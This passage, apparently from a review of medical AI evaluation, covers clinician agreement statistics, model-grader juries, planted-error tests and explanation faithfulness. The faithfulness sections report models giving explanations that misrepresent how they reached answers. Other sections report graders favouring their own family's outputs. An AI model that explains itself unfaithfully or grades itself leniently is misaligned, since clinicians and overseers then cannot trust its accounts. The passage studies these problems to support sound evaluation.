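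The second result seems to conflict with the study of hand surgeons, who agreed poorly on cases chosen because they had more than one accepted treatment. But those surgeons judged accuracy by their own opinion, so a surgeon who preferred another treatment could mark the response down for that. Such preferences have less influence when the criterion is specific, such as whether the response mentions both options.

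The higher rate may have causes besides missing information. HealthBench uses different criteria for different kinds of conversation, and disagreement was highest, at 30%, in the group that tests whether the model asks for context. It may be hard in itself to judge whether a model has asked for enough. The comparison also explains only 3.4% of the variation, so most disagreement has some other source.

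### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the large residual as disagreement, caused by physicians reacting differently to particular items and grading inconsistently. They conclude that the limit on agreement is largely inherent in the task. But their model has no term for the item, so the residual also includes real differences in quality between items that both physicians recognised.

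The residual can be 100% even when physicians agree on every item. If two physicians passed the same 77 of 100 items and failed the other 23, and every criterion had the same pass rate, neither the physician nor the criterion would explain any of the variation.

The published figures make it possible to separate the two parts approximately. The average rate of disagreement between pairs of physicians was about 0.22. If physicians gave their verdicts at random with a 77% pass rate, two of them would disagree at a rate of

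2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354.

Agreement corrected for chance is therefore

1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.354 = 0.38, or about 0.4.

For yes/no labels, the variance from disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree. Here, that variance is 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or about 61%. Subtracting the 2.4% due to differences in leniency leaves about 58%, and the rest of the residual is real differences between items.

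| Source | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 16% |
| Differences between items that the physicians agreed on | 23% |
| Leniency or severity of physicians | 2% |
| Other disagreement and inconsistency | 58% |

Borgohain and Mariathas do not report this split. It is based on their figures, so it is subject to the same rounding and simplifications. It suggests that more than a quarter of the residual is not disagreement, but disagreement is still the largest part of the total.

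Agreement is lower for a team that uses a single criterion. Part of the 0.38 arises because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Among responses judged on the same criterion, agreement is about 23 ÷ (23 + 2 + 58) = 0.28.

### Whether clinicians agree with themselves

The 58% figure reflects both lasting differences of opinion and judgements that a physician might reverse the next day. To tell these apart, the same physician would have to grade the same answer more than once, and no HealthBench physician did.

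Two of the studies of back problems use terms for repeat grading to describe figures that measure something else. Knauer and colleagues use "test–retest reliability" for how similar a model's texts were when they gave it the same question five times. Rossettini and colleagues report "intra-rater" kappas of 0.70 to 1.0, but each reviewer graded three different answers to the same question, so a low value could mean that the chatbot had changed its advice.

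After 14 days, 61 of the 79 German pharmacists rated the same interventions again, and the ICC between a pharmacist's first and second ratings of clinical importance was 0.74. Agreement between different pharmacists, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, stayed below 0.67. The two statistics measure agreement differently, but the pattern suggests that each pharmacist had fairly stable standards, which differed from those of other pharmacists.

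Clinicians may be less consistent when they judge borderline cases again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, an abnormality between harmless and cancerous, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this, they suggest that inconsistency could account for 20–40% of the residual, but this range is a guess based on a different task.

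### What yes/no judgements say about scores from 1 to 5

Yes/no judgements can hide differences in how severely clinicians grade. In the thyroid nodule study, much of the 0.4-point gap between the surgeon and the endocrinologist could have disappeared if both had only marked whether each answer deserved at least a 4. The 2.4% for physicians in HealthBench is therefore no evidence that severity is unimportant on a five-point scale.

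Borgohain and Mariathas contrast their 2.4% with the ICC of 0.43 in MedHELM, as if both measured agreement. Their figure is the share of variation due to the graders, so a low value is good, whereas the ICC is the share due to the answers and should be high. The closest HealthBench counterpart to the ICC is the figure of about 0.4 calculated above, though it is for one physician and the 0.43 is for the average of two.

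Yes/no grades also don't show whether two clinicians differed slightly or completely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated how chatbots handled conversations about suicide risk. Their overall agreement was good, at 0.77 after correction for chance. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other (63 of 229 disagreements). A slightly stricter standard would not explain so large a difference. One clinician may have noticed something the other missed, so a team would want to reread those conversations.

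The effect of missing information probably carries over to five-point scales, because a doctor who has to guess a fact about the patient must do so whatever the scale. Nobody has yet tested this by grading the same answers in both formats.

### When to add graders, cases or information

Adding graders helps when each grader's score already partly reflects the answer being graded. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study of advice after back surgery, reports single-grader ICCs of 0.52 for quality, 0.25 for patient safety and 0.15 for relevance. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the ICC of the average score to at least 0.75 would take three graders for quality, nine for safety and 17 for relevance. Rather than recruit 17 people to score relevance, a team should first check whether the answers differ in relevance, and rewrite the criterion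 if they do.

When the aim is to estimate a model's average performance, grading more cases usually helps more than having more doctors grade each case. Suppose five doctors can each make 40 yes/no judgements. If they all grade the same 40 answers, the margin of error for the model's pass rate is about 8 percentage points, based on approximate HealthBench figures for a single criterion. If each doctor grades 40 different answers, 200 in total, the margin falls to about 5 points. These estimates ignore differences in leniency, which largely cancel out when the same doctors grade both of the models in a comparison. The doctors still need to grade some of the same answers so that the team can measure their agreement, and they need to share every answer where a missed danger would matter.

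The extra cases should include repeated answers to some questions. Zhang and colleagues asked each model every question twice. Their two specialists agreed closely on each answer, but the ICC between a model's first and second answers ranged from −0.05 to 0.68, depending on the model and the criterion. The lowest values arose partly because the scores varied little and partly because the answers really did change.

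**Adding information to the case** is the remedy when graders assume different things about the patient. During the practice round, each grader can write down any missing fact that would have changed their score. If two graders name the same fact, the organising doctor can add it to the case and have the models answer again. If the fact was left out on purpose, to test whether the model asks for it, the case should stay as it is and the criterion should state what the model has to ask for, such as the parathyroid hormone level of the woman with high calcium.

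## Using the grades as evidence

A team that has graded a model's answers and measured how far its graders agree usually wants to draw a larger conclusion from the scores. It may want to know whether a model grader (a language model that marks other models' answers) can replace the clinicians. A developer may cite the scores as evidence that its model reasons soundly, and a hospital may take them as a sign that the model's explanations will help its doctors. All three conclusions need evidence beyond the scores.

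### Checking a model grader against clinicians

Model graders are attractive mainly because they save clinicians' time. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* introduced MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions for which ten experts wrote out the reasoning step by step. Grading models' explanations took people about 62 hours on average, while a model grader took about five.

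The researchers tried the model grader on explanations by twelve models. When it was given the experts' steps, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model had written the explanations. Without the steps, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27, and the grader gave the twelve models average scores of 0.82 to 0.91 out of 1, while the experts gave them 0.45 to 0.76.

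The answer key has to contain reasoning, because a model grader given only the diagnosis can miss poor reasoning about alternatives, as GPT-4o-mini did in the study by M. and colleagues. Scores also depend on which model does the grading. On MedThink-Bench, larger graders gave one model's explanations average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small graders gave the same explanations 0.70 to 0.89.

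Even a correlation of 0.87 doesn't prove that the scores measure sound reasoning. The experts gave their highest reasoning score to MedGemma-27B, which answered only 38% of the questions correctly, and a lower one to OpenAI's o3, which answered 69% correctly. The researchers' explanation is that a model can get part of its reasoning right and still reach a wrong answer, or reason badly and reach a right one. The scores may also favour models that write out more of the expected steps, in which case a short but sound explanation would lose marks.

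In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a grader, giving it the scoring criteria but no expert reasoning to compare with. DeepSeek-R1 explained the treatment plans of 200 fertility patients, once with each of three prompts. One prompt had no examples, one had five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, and one had six examples that doctors had selected to cover the main treatments and written out in detail. Two reproductive physicians and GPT-4o scored all 600 explanations from 1 to 5.

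| Prompt | Physicians' average for clinical accuracy | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| Random examples | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Selected examples | 4.18 | 3.98 |

The physicians found the third prompt clearly better on this criterion and two others, while GPT-4o gave nearly every explanation a 4 on every criterion. The physicians noticed errors in the explanations, including one about a couple who needed genetic testing of their embryos. The test requires doctors to inject a single sperm into each egg so that stray DNA doesn't contaminate the sample. With the two weaker prompts, the model recommended ordinary IVF because the man's sperm was normal.

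A grader like this can still appear to agree with physicians. If all the physicians' scores are between 3 and 5, a grader that always gives a 4 is within one point of them every time. A test of a model grader should therefore include answers that clinicians consider clearly better and clearly worse, to see whether it scores the better ones higher. D'Amario and colleagues found GPT-4o too inconsistent even for the simpler job of identifying which option a model had chosen.

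### A jury of three models

In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough check, using 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Two specialists discussed each case and wrote down their diagnoses and reasoning, which served as the answer key. A jury of three model graders (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) then scored 3,334 diagnoses, most of them made by language models, from 1 to 5 on four measures. The jury's score was the average of the three graders' scores.

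The specialists scored only 330 of the 3,334 diagnoses, so the evidence about the jury's accuracy comes from those 330. A second group of specialists rescored 30 of them.

The jury marked about a point lower than the specialists. To correct for this, the researchers calibrated the jury with a curve that converts a model grader's score into the score specialists tended to give the same answers. The curve never reverses the order of two scores. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared difference from the first specialists' scores.

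| Measure | Jury's average shortfall before calibration | Jury's typical error before | Jury's typical error after | Second specialists' typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.14 | 1.8 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| Patient safety | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.9 |

Calibration is designed to remove the average shortfall, and it did so on all four measures, so the typical error is more informative. A calibrated score for reasoning is still off by about one point, compared with about 1.13 if one point had been added to every score. Calibration also left the order of the answers almost unchanged. The jury's rank correlation with the specialists on reasoning was 0.66 before and 0.63 after.

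The second group of specialists agreed with the first no better than the jury did. The two groups' rank correlation on reasoning was 0.31, though with only 30 diagnoses the 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.61. When clinicians disagree this much, matching their agreement with each other is an easy standard to meet. In *MedHELM*, too, a jury of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other (ICC 0.47 against 0.43).

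The one-point gap could mean that the jury was too strict or that the specialists were too lenient. Calibration matches the jury's grades to the specialists' in either case, so a hospital whose doctors grade differently would need to calibrate the jury again.

Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe-risk errors, in which the first specialists scored a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and another grader scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the risky diagnoses (4 of 95) and the second specialists on 16.7% (probably 2 of 12), so one fewer error would have halved the specialists' rate.

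The jury also had an advantage, because a grader that marks everything a point lower will seldom give the 4 or 5 that this kind of error requires. The 4.2% rate comes from scores before calibration. Calibration raises the average score, so the rate may not hold for the calibrated scores, which are the ones the researchers want others to trust.

Some of the jury's apparent errors were due to mistakes by the specialists or gaps in the jury's instructions. In one case the specialists gave a low safety score because they thought the answer had left out tuberculosis, though it hadn't. In another they knew that a stroke patient was young, but the jury's instructions didn't include the patient's age. The three models also tended to make errors on the same diagnoses. At least one model made a severe-risk error on eight diagnoses, and at least two did on five of those eight, so adding similar models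 may not help much.

### How a model grader can agree with clinicians and still miss danger

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine model graders with ten physicians. The graders marked short answers to fill-in-the-blank exam questions as right or wrong, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. Individual physicians averaged a kappa of 0.709 with the majority verdict of the other nine.

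The "caution" in the earlier title refers to abstaining. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. Kappa doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated without abstentions. If anything, excluding them raises the physicians' kappa, since they were tested only on answers they felt able to judge. But a hospital that used the model grader would get a definite verdict on answers that some physicians would have passed to a colleague.

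Abstaining is different from weighing risk, and a one-word answer contains no reasoning to grade. More generally, high agreement can hide missed dangers, as with the lopsided set of answers earlier. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives constructed examples in which a model grader agrees with clinicians on 90% of notes each time, but catches 90% of the unsafe notes when they are common and none when they are rare.

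Disagreement can also be concentrated among the most serious items. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two model graders labelled facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. A clinician independently labelled 20 of the facts and never differed from the models by more than one level. Overall agreement was respectable, with a linear weighted kappa of 0.63, but the clinician agreed on only three of the seven facts the models called critical.

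Model graders aren't consistently harsher or more lenient than clinicians about safety. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, a jury of models was within one point of clinicians on 79–93% of scores, similar to the 63–93% among clinicians themselves. But the jury's scores for clinical safety were 0.95 points lower than the clinicians' scores. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model graders accepted more answers than the stricter of two clinicians.

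The largest gap was in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), where a model grader rated 44% of 120 answers unsafe and the majority of human graders rated only 6.7% unsafe. The model grader flagged all eight answers that the human majority considered unsafe, but also about 45 that the majority considered safe. It could be useful as a first filter, since clinicians would need to read only 53 answers instead of 120, but its 44% would be more than six times too high as an estimate of how often the model gives unsafe advice.

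Planting errors is a more direct way to test a model grader. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, put eight kinds of error into 416 records of AI systems working with patients' electronic files. Six model graders did better when they could see the clinical evidence. Seeing the AI system's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered their detection rate for misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points. Anyone grading explanations always sees the reasoning, and a confident account of a wrong value may persuade them. Model graders combined with a rule-based checker that had the full record caught 97% of the planted errors.

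*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing model graders on known errors that range from minor to life-threatening. The test also needs enough errors. If a model grader caught all four planted errors in the small hospital team's protocol, its true detection rate could still be as low as 40%. The team would need to plant about 36 errors, and the grader would have to catch them all, for the team to be reasonably sure that the rate was above 90%.

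The model grader should preferably come from a different developer than the model it grades. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than unrelated models did. Rouillard and colleagues found almost no such bias, perhaps because their jury had a detailed answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the related risk that a grader may overlook the errors its own family of models tends to make.

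Clinicians' grading needs to be tested too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends having several clinicians apply the same criteria to the same cases without seeing the model grader's scores or one another's. It cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's opinion was treated as correct.

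### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Clinicians' grades can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because models that reached a diagnosis in different ways could write identical text.

Researchers outside medicine had already shown that models' explanations can misrepresent how they reached their answers. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could steer models' answers with features of the prompt that the explanations never mentioned. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also justify answers after the fact when nobody has planted anything in the prompt, at rates that vary widely between models.

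To test faithfulness, a researcher changes a detail in the case and checks whether the answer and the explanation change with it. In the high-calcium case, the researcher could change the parathyroid hormone level from raised to suppressed, which should rule out primary hyperparathyroidism.

| Diagnosis | Explanation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Mentions the suppressed hormone | Fits a faithful explanation |
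| Changes | Still calls the hormone raised | The explanation doesn't show why the diagnosis changed |
| Stays the same | Mentions the suppressed hormone | The model read the result but misjudged or dismissed it |
| Stays the same | Still calls the hormone raised | The explanation doesn't describe this patient |

Even the first row isn't proof. The model might have changed its diagnosis for another reason and then mentioned the hormone because it was in the case.

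Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran this kind of test on 14 models, using four sets of medical questions. They reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. After 72.9% of these edits, the model gave the same answer and its explanation didn't mention the change. For example, when they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama-3.1-8B still explained how to prevent the acute form.

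The evidence against the models is that their explanations ignored the edits, not that their answers stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Some of the explanations may have been reasonable too, because a good explanation needn't mention a patient's age if it makes no difference. The 72.9% therefore probably overestimates how often the explanations were unfaithful.

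However, Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the written reasoning and asked the models to continue from it, and when they told the models to answer without writing any reasoning. The models may have worked out the answer again from the question, but in that case the written reasoning didn't produce it.

The rate for HuatuoGPT-o1, from the same family as the model whose answers the endocrinologist graded, was 80%. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but it performed poorly. It got only 24% of the questions right and changed its answer after 44% of the edits that altered clinical evidence. The rate is available only for fairly small open models, because the researchers couldn't read the reasoning of the closed ones, which included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

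In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one of these concepts at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, so they conclude that most of the cited concepts did not drive the decision.

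That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. When several findings point to the same disease, a good doctor would keep the diagnosis without one of them. Deleting the woman's tiredness, for example, shouldn't change a diagnosis that rests on her calcium and hormone levels. Models also change their answers for no good reason. Bolla and colleagues tested this separately by having GPT-4o-mini reword the questions without changing their clinical content.

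| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, deleting a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. Some of the 23.3% is therefore probably due to instability rather than the deleted concept.

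Instability could also explain why deletions in the study changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones. Low-confidence answers change more readily whatever the researcher deletes, and they are more often wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

Another problem is that their worked example counts two of the model's own conclusions as having driven its answer. A newborn has a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini diagnoses DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can leave a child with too little parathyroid hormone. Three of the five concepts the model cites count as having driven the answer, and two of those are DiGeorge syndrome itself and low parathyroid hormone, neither of which is a finding in the case.

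*Walk the Talk?* (2025) reduced the problem of instability by collecting 50 responses to each question. It compared how much each concept influenced a model's answers with how much the explanations implied it did. On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 had a faithfulness score of 0.50, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.77, and the newer models scored lower. Patient demographics had little influence on the GPT models' answers, and the explanations were faithful in seldom giving them as reasons. Clinical tests often had a large influence that the explanations didn't always reflect.

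These studies give good reason to doubt that a medical explanation shows how the model reached its answer, but their percentages depend heavily on the method and mostly describe small or older models. A team that wants to test its own model can have a clinician choose edits that ought to change the diagnosis, such as reversing the hormone result. It should give the model each version several times and include harmless rewordings for comparison. Clinicians can then grade its explanations for the original and edited cases, so the test still depends on their judgement.

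Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the team wants to claim. A doctor can use a correct, checkable argument about one patient regardless of how the model produced it. But a developer who claims that the model will reason equally well about the next patient needs to know that the written argument helped produce the answer.

### Whether explanations help doctors

A sound explanation could still fail to improve a doctor's decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested this in a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step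 reasoning.

| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no help, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Radiologists also did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the other two formats, by 7.2 points over the bare diagnosis and 9.7 over the differential. But GPT-4's own diagnosis was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning, in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the differential list. Some of the radiologists' gain may therefore have come from better advice rather than a better explanation.

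The researchers checked for this in two ways and got different results. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that allowed for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared, and radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the differential. They point out that this second comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. The format probably has some effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the 12.2 points it accounts for.

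Radiologists were much more likely to follow wrong advice when they saw a differential diagnosis than when they saw step-by-step reasoning or a diagnosis alone. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. They repeated a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it came alone. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others, whereas step-by-step reasoning gives them something to check.

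The contrast is large, but each format was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, and the formats weren't all wrong on the same cases. Radiologists who would have made the same mistake without help also count as having followed the advice, so the difference could partly reflect harder cases in the differential group.

Errors in the explanation made little difference to whether radiologists agreed with a correct step-by-step diagnosis. They agreed 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it was not. An explanation that deserved a 2 for reasoning could therefore have been about as effective as one that deserved a 5, at least when the diagnosis was right. The radiologists also found the formats about equally helpful, although they did better with one than with the others, so their opinion of the advice was a poor guide to its effect.

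This experiment is indirect evidence about grades because it compared formats and didn't test whether higher-scoring explanations led to better decisions. The Penda Health study has a similar limitation. Its grades show that an AI tool helped clinicians, but not whether better explanations would have helped them more.

A direct test would have other doctors diagnose cases for which clinicians have already graded the model's explanations. Each doctor would receive, at random, a high-scoring explanation, a low-scoring one or none. The model's diagnosis would be the same in all three groups. Some of the diagnoses should be wrong, because a persuasive argument for the wrong disease might earn a good grade from a hurried clinician and also do the most harm. For the woman with high calcium, the low-scoring explanation could be the one that calls her parathyroid hormone suppressed. Researchers could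 then ask the doctors what they would do for the next patient with a suppressed hormone, to see whether they had noticed the mistake or come to believe it.
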